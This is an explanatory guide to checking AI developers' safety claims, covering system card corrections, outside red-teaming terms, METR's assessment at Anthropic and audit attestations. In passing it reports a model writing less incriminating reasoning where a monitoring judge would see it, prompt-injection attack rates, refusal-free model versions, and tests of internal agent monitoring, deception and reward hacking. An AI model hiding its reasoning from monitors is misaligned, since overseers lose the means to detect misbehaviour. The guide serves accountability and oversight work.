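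| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 10 February 2026, after 5 days | A score goes from 70.7% to 70.6%, and a commitment covers "all future frontier models" above a certain level instead of "all future models" | The score was wrong, and the new wording matches the Opus 4.5 card |
| GPT-5.5 (ConductAtlas) | 24 April 2026 | Section on safeguards for access through the programming interface | Additional information |
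| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 3 June 2026, after 6 days | A test setting goes from a limit of 1 million tokens (units of text) to no limit | Correction |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 9 September 2026, after 6 days | More caveats on the alignment tests, and one comparison chart removed | Clarification, and "to reduce confusion" |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 22 September 2026, after 19 days | New HealthBench scores | The earlier runs had a misconfiguration |

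Anthropic updated another score in the Opus 4.6 card on 17 February, twelve days after the model came out.

A changelog is a good sign, since a developer that wanted to hide a mistake would be unlikely to list it. But some of these changes affect what a reader should conclude. The word "frontier" in the Opus 4.6 card narrows a promise, and an outsider can test Anthropic's explanation by reading the original wording in the Opus 4.5 card. The change to the Opus 4.8 card means that, for six days, a reader who compared its result with that of a rival limited to a million tokens was making an unfair comparison. OpenAI's 22 September entry for Astra gives the reason for the new HealthBench scores but omits the old scores, so only someone with a copy from the first 19 days can tell how much they changed.

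### Seven claims from the Astra card

The table grades seven claims from the card. The third column lists what would raise a claim's grade or, if it already has the top grade, what checking it requires.

| Claim | Grade | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Astra scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, against 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Checkable | An account, the public test, and the same grader and settings |
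| Attackers hiding instructions in other content succeed in 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for Sol | Documented | Gray Swan's own report, with the checkpoint and dates |
| A version without refusals scores 0.35 at predicting how mutations change a protein, below the 0.60 threshold | Documented | An evaluator with access to that version and to the unpublished laboratory data |
| Astra has not reached the Critical level for biology | Scores documented, judgement asserted | The reasons for each threshold, and the experts' answers on which OpenAI drew |
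| Astra has not reached the High level for AI self-improvement | Scores documented, judgement asserted | The thresholds, the tasks, and the results of repeated runs |
| Astra gets about 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol in simulated coding work | Documented | The transcripts, the instructions to the judge, and a sample that humans have rechecked |
| The safeguards are sufficient for public launch | Asserted | The internal Safeguards Report and the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |

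The HealthBench claim is the only one that anyone with a little money can check. The 8.5% figure comes from a named outside organisation, which is more than many cards offer, but it is OpenAI that reports it.

The result without refusals can never become checkable, and should not, because releasing a model with its refusals removed would be dangerous. It could be attested, since OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of this kind for other tests. The ordinary Astra scored 0.40 on the same protein task, higher than the version without refusals, although removing refusals should if anything raise the score. Perhaps the two runs differed by chance, or the two versions had different training. OpenAI put the higher figure in its table, which is the cautious choice when a high score is a cause for concern.

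The judgement on the Critical level for biology is the most detailed. OpenAI defines Critical as, roughly, helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the whole job without a human. It set a threshold for each of four prediction tests, and Astra scored below all four. Astra came closest on a test about packaging a virus used in gene therapy, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Sol had scored 0.529 on the same test.

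An outsider can confirm that 0.528 is less than 0.600 but has to trust that 0.600 is the right threshold. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and difficult to set, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also describes the tests as proxies. A model might predict mutations poorly and still give an expert useful help with some other step, so even a perfect set of scores would not fully support the claim.

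Thresholds can also change between system cards. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi noticed that Anthropic had reworded its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old wording covered models that significantly help attackers, while the new wording requires a model to substitute for scarce human expertise, a harder threshold to reach. Anthropic calls the change a revision in its policy document but a clarification in the system card. Anyone who reads "not crossed" in two successive cards should check that both refer to the same threshold.

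In one test of AI self-improvement, the model has to find real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 out of 41, which OpenAI says is below its threshold for High without giving the threshold beside the score. With 41 bugs, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%. One more solved bug would have put Astra over an 80% threshold, but a 95% threshold would be above the whole interval, so the decision would be safe. OpenAI also had other tests to consider, but a reader can't tell how close this result was to the threshold.

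OpenAI presents its result on misbehaviour flags differently in two documents. Its *Safety Overview*, a summary for the general public, reports that Astra gets roughly half as many higher-severity flags as Sol across more than 54,000 simulated tasks. In the alignment section of the system card, OpenAI adds that the result is more useful as a signal about its own internal use than as a measure of safety for customers. The judge looked for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Part of the fall could therefore come from Astra writing less down. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because other tests in the card that look at actions also favour Astra, but the reported 53% reduction probably overstates the improvement.

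The last claim is the closest the card comes to an overall rating. OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient after reading an internal report, but the card contains only a public summary of that report. OpenAI says the full version includes details that could help attackers, which is plausible. Even so, outsiders can see weaker support for this claim, the most important in the card, than for any other.

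Anthropic does give an explicit rating, but its rating for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) depends on an earlier one. In the system card, Anthropic starts from its assessment that Claude Fable 5 poses "very low" alignment risk, then argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new worrying properties. To check that, an outsider would need the evidence on Fable 5 and a reason to think it carries over. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar objection to the "very low" rating for Opus 4.8: some of the behavioural measures may not measure what they should, the model may notice that it is being tested, and the AI judges are very similar to the model they assess. The paper concludes that the card offers more reassurance than the evidence supports, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

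### What reporting standards ask for

Several groups have written down what a good test report should contain, including the STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a more general format after reviewing 25 earlier works and interviewing 10 experts. They ask for justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout, and for six kinds of information: who did the testing, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work.

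They then scored 20 reports published from 2023 to 2025 by developers and outside testers, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what was tested (1.25). They did worst on access and resources (0.35) and on how testers were chosen and paid (0.15), which are the details an outsider most needs to judge independence. Scores could differ widely within a single company. Google DeepMind's four reports ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

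The scores measure how fully each report described its tests, so a badly run test could score well if it was described candidly. The ten earlier reports average 0.87 and the ten later ones 0.86, which doesn't suggest that reporting got worse over the period. However, 20 reports are too few to be sure, and the newest dates from February 2025.

By these criteria, the Astra card covers its methods and the limits of its tests well, but it covers the testers less well. In the passages on Irregular and SecureBio, OpenAI describes both organisations and their results, but not how it chose them or whether it paid them.

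### Tests that never reach the card

A system card can pass all the checks above and still mislead, because the developer chooses which tests to report. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

Selective reporting can mislead even when each test is run honestly. Suppose a model refuses 83% of one kind of harmful request. A test with 100 such requests has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so results will vary around 83%. If the developer runs five sets of 100 and publishes only the best, the published figure will average about 87%. An auditor who examined only the published run would find nothing wrong, because the transcripts would be genuine and the arithmetic correct. The same problem occurs on a larger scale if a developer tests for ten dangers and reports only the seven where the model did well.

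Some omissions have good reasons. ISED tells evaluators to withhold weapons-related questions, successful attack methods, and test sets that would leak into training data. It suggests giving trusted bodies such as governments more detail than the public. An outsider can therefore ask whether anyone else has seen the missing results.

Readers can also compare the list of tests in a card with the list in the previous one. Any test dropped without explanation is worth asking about. In the Astra card, OpenAI explains several removals. It dropped two older cyber tests because models had come close to the maximum score, and it reported two biology tests one last time before retiring them. In one of the biology tests, a label in the test environment revealed how many of the five candidate answers were right. Outsiders could not have found this flaw, and OpenAI discovered it only by reading transcripts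 of earlier checkpoints that had noticed it.

This comparison can't reveal a test that the developer ran once, disliked and never mentioned. To find one, an outsider would need either a list of tests that the developer committed to before seeing any results, or a regulator with the power to ask for the complete log.

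## Checking red-teaming and outside test reports

Developers often say that experts red-teamed a model or that someone tested it independently. Readers need to know the terms on which the testers worked to judge how much such a claim tells them. For example, an outside tester with access to internal records may find results that are missing from the system card.

### Nine questions to ask

- Who did the work? A reader who has a name can look up the testers' other reports and ask them whether they agree with the developer's summary.
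- Which checkpoint did they test? In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors of o3, one of its reasoning models, received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The reader needs to know which of them produced a given result.
- When did they test it? Testing that started after the release could not have influenced the decision to release.
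- How long did they have? A day's work can turn up an obvious problem, but a day without findings means little.
- What access did they have? Testers with only the public product can't learn what the model does when its safeguards are off.
- Who paid them? Testers who depend on a developer's fees have a reason to keep it happy.
- Who approved the staff? A developer that can reject individual testers could keep out its harshest critics, though it may also need to screen people for security.
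- Who could redact the report? A redaction right is a contractual power to have information removed before publication. A veto is stronger, because it lets the developer stop the report altogether.
- Did the testers publish under their own name? If the only account is in the developer's system card, the developer chose what to include.

The table applies these questions to two real claims. One is the sentence about human red-teaming in OpenAI's public safety summary for Astra. The other comes from METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments.

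| Question | OpenAI's sentence on human red-teaming | METR's review of Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Not named | Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes |
| Which checkpoint? | Not given | None, since they reviewed a document |
| When? | Not given | Published 20 October 2026, on a report from August |
| For how long? | Not given | They call the review "relatively lightweight" |
| With what access? | Not given | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report only |
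| Who paid? | Not given | METR takes no payment for risk assessments |
| Who approved the staff? | Not given | Not covered in the scope statement |
| Who could redact? | Not given | Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication, and made no redactions |
| Published under own name? | No report mentioned | Yes, on METR's website |

The claim about human red-teaming is only asserted. OpenAI could raise it to documented by adding one sentence that gives a name, a checkpoint and a number of hours. METR's review is attested but limited in scope. Jurkovic and colleagues read and judged Anthropic's argument without testing a model, so they could have missed an error in Anthropic's data.

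An outsider can sometimes find a missing detail in the tester's own publications. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic cites external testing without naming the tester in that line. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes a 22 September summary of its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5. Anthropic published the system card the same day. METR is therefore a likely candidate, though the matching dates don't prove that Anthropic meant METR.

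The same list contains ten METR reviews or tests from October 2025 to early November 2026 that each covered a single company's work, seven for Anthropic and three for OpenAI. We can learn little from this about safety at Google or xAI, because a company has to give METR access first.

### Time and access

The length of the work matters most when the testers found nothing. Suppose that a model has a serious flaw, and that a skilled team would find it on average once in T hours of trying. If finds come at random, the chance of missing the flaw in h hours is

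e^(−h/T)

With T = 100, a team misses the flaw 67% of the time in 40 hours of work and about 2% of the time in 400. A team can't find a flaw that isn't there, so the likelihood ratio of an empty result is 1/0.67, or about 1.5, after 40 hours, and about 55 after 400. An outsider who started at even odds would be 60% confident that the flaw is absent in the first case and 98% in the second.

This assumes that the team has the access it needs. If the flaw appears only in a version without refusals, and the team can test only the public product, more hours of testing won't help.

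The access reviewers need depends on the claim they are checking. A developer's internal risk report is enough to judge whether the reasoning is coherent, but not whether the data are right. To find out what a model can do, testers need the model itself, preferably with its safeguards off. They learn more if they can also read its raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR this kind of access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Checking claims about the company, such as how fast it is improving its models, requires internal records and interviews with staff.

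Testers also need freedom in how they use their access. OpenAI describes its independent lab work as open-ended testing, in which outside teams apply their own methods. Such testing provides stronger evidence than having an outside team rerun the developer's tests, because a rerun can repeat the original mistakes.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside work of this kind so far. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do AI research, and whether a bottleneck was likely to slow it down. These questions matter for safety because a company whose models help build their successors faster could reach dangerous capabilities with little warning.

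METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small unsigned website, puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff held about 15 interviews. According to extracts quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing power, headcount, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. Two Anthropic researchers met them often and collected data for them.

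Anthropic declined a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive, and the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. It could look at sample tasks and answers behind Anthropic's scores, but it couldn't produce its own. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, so METR reached no conclusion on that.

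Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

Part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the overall uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate could range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

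When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate has doubled and the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR called the attribution substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

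Some of the evidence was very loose. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive with it as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A researcher who can set up an experiment 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the results, so this figure is compatible with the pace of progress doubling.

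METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It said that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detail, and that it wasn't confident in its current assessment.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence, which they did.

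The published version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers get METR's overall conclusions, the AECI growth rates and general descriptions of the interviews. They also get codenames for three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October, and the dates when models became available to most Anthropic staff, which an outsider could not learn from product launches.

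The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. An outsider can check part of the benchmark trend using public models, although thezvi notes that with these alone, one could still argue that Anthropic had a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration. The conclusion that there are no bottlenecks matters most for the future, but the public has little more than METR's judgement to support it. METR acknowledges that the report is not transparent about its evidence and that readers have to rely on METR far more than is ideal.

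Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to achieve it and so increase the risks METR worries about.

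This is a good reason to withhold a training method, but a weaker one to withhold a total that reveals no method. Readers can't tell how much of the redacted material was of each kind. According to METR, some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

Even so, METR's access gave the public information that Anthropic's own report had not. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative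 than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator meant only to reassure the public would probably not have published the second judgment.

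### Which terms applied

Three weeks before METR's report came out, Anthropic had described much more generous terms. Reuters reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings and could require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR could question in public.

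METR's redaction statement gives Anthropic rights over any non-public information, which is far broader than what Anthropic described in October. This does not necessarily mean that Anthropic broke its word, because the evidence suggests that the acceleration assessment ran under older terms. McCandlish wrote that the work had begun well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it. Jurkovic and colleagues, whose review came out five days after the announcement, explain that Anthropic's veto applied to them because they had been engaged earlier, and they expected different terms in future.

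So Anthropic worked with METR under at least two sets of terms that autumn, and a reader needs a report's redaction statement, not just its date, to tell which applied. METR usually puts this statement near the top, and the wording varies a lot. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers four companies, METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted except where the report notes it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported no redactions, despite the veto. The acceleration assessment had far more redactions than either, but METR had also seen far more that was worth redacting. Ranking the three from fewest redactions to most would put the review with the least access first.

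Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators:

- In the first, they carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- In the third, they get access similar to an employee's, with publication rights like those in the second. METR is so far the only evaluator here.

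"Externally evaluated by SecureBio" and "externally evaluated by METR" would therefore mean different things, even at the same company in the same month.

Accounts differ on what lies outside the third tier. Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, lists them as categories that Anthropic may ask METR to remove. This matters because METR can tell readers whether its conclusions depend on a document it saw and had to remove, but can report only a gap if it never saw the document.

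The first METR report under the new terms will show how narrow the redactions are in practice. Details of training methods might count as architecture, so some of what Anthropic removed in November could be removed again.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessments

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI had agreements for embedded assessments with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming; Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with access to internal systems.

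Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce staff will work on site and assess how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to measure). They can read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and written arguments for a model's safety. They can also use some of their own tests.

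| | METR's acceleration assessment | METR's embedded staff at Anthropic | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Announced 15 October 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews, without use of unreleased models | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | A handful of models, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
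| Payment | None, apart from free tokens | None, under METR's general policy | None, apart from computing, devices and workspace |
| What the developer can have removed | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined categories | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | That redactions happened, and whether findings depended on them | The nature of redactions, and whether it thinks them justified | Requests that OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

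OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff before they start, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A refused request is a useful trace because it shows that something exists which the company preferred not to share. If Transluce could not publish these refusals, a reader could not tell whether it had overlooked a document or had not been allowed to see it.

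Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but its agreement with OpenAI prevents it from publishing results on such models. This could hide important evidence. According to thezvi, adding more of Anthropic's internal models to the METR assessment raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it harder to argue that progress had not sped up. Under a rule like OpenAI's, METR would have had to leave those models out.

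The unredacted version of Transluce's findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI's managers therefore can't filter what Transluce tells the committee, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the public will not see the unredacted findings.

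Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell its staff only if OpenAI formally attests to the statement or Apollo has independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a planned test before a release. Apollo could look for a log that shows the gap and publish based on that. If there is no log, it could ask OpenAI to sign a confirmation of the engineer's statement. A signed confirmation would be stronger evidence than the interview, because a false one could expose the company to legal trouble. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so.

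The rule can also keep out the remarks most worth publishing, because companies often don't want to confirm them and some leave no document behind. A refusal to confirm a remark is weak evidence by itself, since the remark might be false, true but sensitive, or something the company hasn't had time to check. Several refusals on the same subject would be more informative. The rule does protect OpenAI from the publication of rumours and misunderstandings, which are a real risk when a visitor interviews people for a few weeks.

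Transluce will record the conditions of its work using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. When evaluators report their terms in the same order and wording, readers can compare evaluations and notice omissions more easily. AEF-1 covers only the conditions of the work, so a report that meets it can still contain a bad test.

Publication terms matter even when outside testers do good work. Staff from METR and Redwood Research stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents in July and August 2026. They wrote a long internal report but only a short public summary, and had not verified the fixes OpenAI reported.

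### Who chooses the evaluator

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Critics argue that the access falls short of the "employee-level" standard that Anthropic described, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. However, Transluce calls the pilot a first step, and both organisations say they intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment using broader and deeper access. They have not settled the details.

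Experts also told Reuters they were concerned about the reviews' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose the reviewers. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source said Anthropic later became more open in the talks. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be transparent about access limits and redactions.

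"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and processes that have been examined for decades. He expects a team of six to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Krell would still rather have the arrangement than not, and other specialists quoted in the article welcomed it.

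His point means that six people with access to everything may look closely at only a small part of it, so an outsider reading a clean report should ask which parts they examined. A report of a problem depends less on coverage, because one well-documented failure is enough to show that a failure happened.

METR's *Featured Research* page states that it takes no compensation for risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. METR relies on donations, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A developer can't directly threaten that funding, but it can stop giving METR access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

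Staff moving between evaluators and developers is another source of pressure. During the Anthropic assessment, one METR team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The disclosure is reassuring about this case, but it also shows why checks on who did the work should include where the testers have recently worked or applied for jobs.

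An example with invented numbers illustrates how much an evaluator's independence matters. A developer claims that its risk is low, and an outsider initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. An independent evaluator endorses the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. A friendly evaluator, who wants to be invited back, endorses it 98% of the time when it is true and 70% when it is false.

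| Evaluator | Belief after an endorsement | Belief after a criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 11% |
| Friendly | 58% | 6% |

Criticism from an evaluator friendly to the developer is stronger evidence than the same criticism from an independent evaluator, because a friendly evaluator is more reluctant to criticize. Its endorsements add little evidence for the same reason. Readers who are unsure how independent an evaluator is should therefore pay most attention to what it says against the developer's interest.

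They can also look at the evaluator's record. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that a survey of model use had too few respondents, coarse questions and unhelpful framing, and thought the survey gave little information about the overall level of risk. About three months after publishing the review, METR began another assessment at Anthropic. This record makes it less likely that METR is merely friendly to the company. It is also a good sign about Anthropic, which invited METR back.

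METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of it through other collaborations, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, raises a more basic worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. She argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims about loss of control that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. She thinks safety standards can't develop in such a field if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

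Her argument is hard to answer in the case of METR's own assessment, which came out six weeks later. METR's staff disagreed about evidence they had all seen, so other experts with the same evidence might have reached a different view. In a settled field such as financial accounting, readers can accept a competent auditor's verdict without seeing the ledgers because most auditors would agree on it. Readers of METR's report can't see the underlying evidence either, and they have less reason to expect that other experts would agree with its judgement.

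Congress could see the evidence without waiting for Anthropic to publish it. thezvi endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows about the pace of its research. The report would be easy to request because everyone involved agrees that it exists.

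## Reading audit attestations and legal filings

Investors can't see the records behind a company's accounts, so they rely on a short signed statement from an auditor, written in a fairly standard form. AI developers are beginning to get similar statements about safety, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire auditors every year. A reader who knows the parts of the form can quickly work out how much a statement covers.

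### The parts of an attestation

Suppose Company A publishes this invented statement:

> We examined whether Company A followed sections 2 to 4 of its Safety Policy, version 3, when it released models between 1 January and 30 June. We read 8 of its 40 release files and interviewed nine employees. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that Company A did not follow those sections. This was a limited-assurance engagement. Signed, Auditor B, 14 August.

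The claim is that Company A followed a policy, so the auditor takes no view on whether the models are safe or the policy is good. The criteria are sections 2 to 4 of version 3, so if section 5 covers models that only employees use, the audit did not check compliance with that part. The version number matters because Company A could have passed by deleting a demanding rule that was in version 2.

An attestation for a period ending on 30 June does not cover a model released on 2 July. Some attestations cover a single day and confirm only that a procedure existed on that day.

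The auditor examined files for eight of the 40 releases. If two of the 40 releases broke the policy and the auditor picked files at random, the chance of missing both is (32/40) × (31/39), or about 64%. Readers can't calculate this chance from an attestation that omits the sample size.

"Nothing came to our attention" is the usual wording for limited assurance, the lower of the two standard levels of confidence. Reasonable assurance, the higher level, requires the auditor to do enough work to state positively that the company followed the policy. An auditor can also qualify the opinion, reject the company's claim, or decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue that AI auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditors in other fields already do.

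The last parts are who signed and what they stand to lose. Auditor B's contract probably limits who may rely on its work, so a journalist who read the statement online would be unlikely to win a lawsuit over a mistake in it. A licensing body that could stop Auditor B from working would be a stronger deterrent. Someone inside the company may also sign. Chief executives of American public companies personally certify the companies' financial reports, and can go to prison for wilfully certifying a false one. California's AI safety law has no equivalent for safety documents.

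Even experienced readers expect too much of audits. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where much of the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise far less.

### Tests, certificates and policy audits

Companies sometimes cite three quite different things as outside confirmation of their safety work.

| | Test of a model | Management-system certificate | Audit against the safety policy |
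|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | One or more checkpoints | The organisation's procedures for managing AI | Records of what the company did |
| Question it answers | What does the model do under these conditions? | Does the organisation have the procedures that the standard requires, and use them? | Did the company keep its promises? |
| What it leaves open | Whether customers get the same checkpoint | How any model behaves, and whether a given release followed the policy | Whether the promises were adequate |

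The best-known certificate of this kind is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. An organisation that adopts it sets objectives for its AI work, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, reviews its own performance and corrects problems. A certification body checks these arrangements, normally returns every year, and renews the certificate every three years. The organisation decides which products and offices the certificate covers. The standard doesn't require models to reach a particular score.

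In this invented case, a company breaks its own safety policy but its certificate remains valid. Company A's policy requires 200 hours of red-teaming before any release and allows no exceptions. The company gets its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in March. In May a competitor is about to launch, so the head of product releases a model after 50 hours. She files an exception form with her reasons and schedules a review, as the company's management procedures require. In June the certification auditor returns, finds the form complete and the review scheduled, and confirms the certificate.

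Nobody has lied, because Company A has a working system for recording and reviewing departures from its rules, which is roughly what the certificate covers. But the company broke its safety policy, and an auditor could find that out in an afternoon by comparing the red-teaming log with the 200-hour rule. Even if the model did well in an outside test, the company would still have broken its policy.

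The certificate has some value here because the management system produced the exception form that makes the breach easy to find. An outsider who sees a certificate can therefore reasonably expect records to exist, and can ask for an audit that uses them.

### Grading the promises

An audit against a company's own policy can only be as demanding as the policy. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the policies, usually called safety frameworks, in which twelve developers describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Working for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, they scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

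Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are only partly due to demanding criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The scores measure what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that companies may not do what they have documented. A company could score 34% and ignore its framework, or score 8% and do far more than it had written down. A company's top grade from SaferAI is therefore not evidence that it ran a particular test.

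The grading does show how much a later audit could establish. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. If Company A promises that it "may consider pausing" when a model crosses a threshold, an honest auditor would have to pass it whether it pauses or not. An auditor could check a promise to stop training within 24 hours by looking for the time at which training stopped.

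Frameworks also change, and Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened earlier commitments, sometimes without a changelog or justification. Before reading an attestation of compliance, an outsider should compare the framework version named in it with the previous one.

### How deep an audit goes

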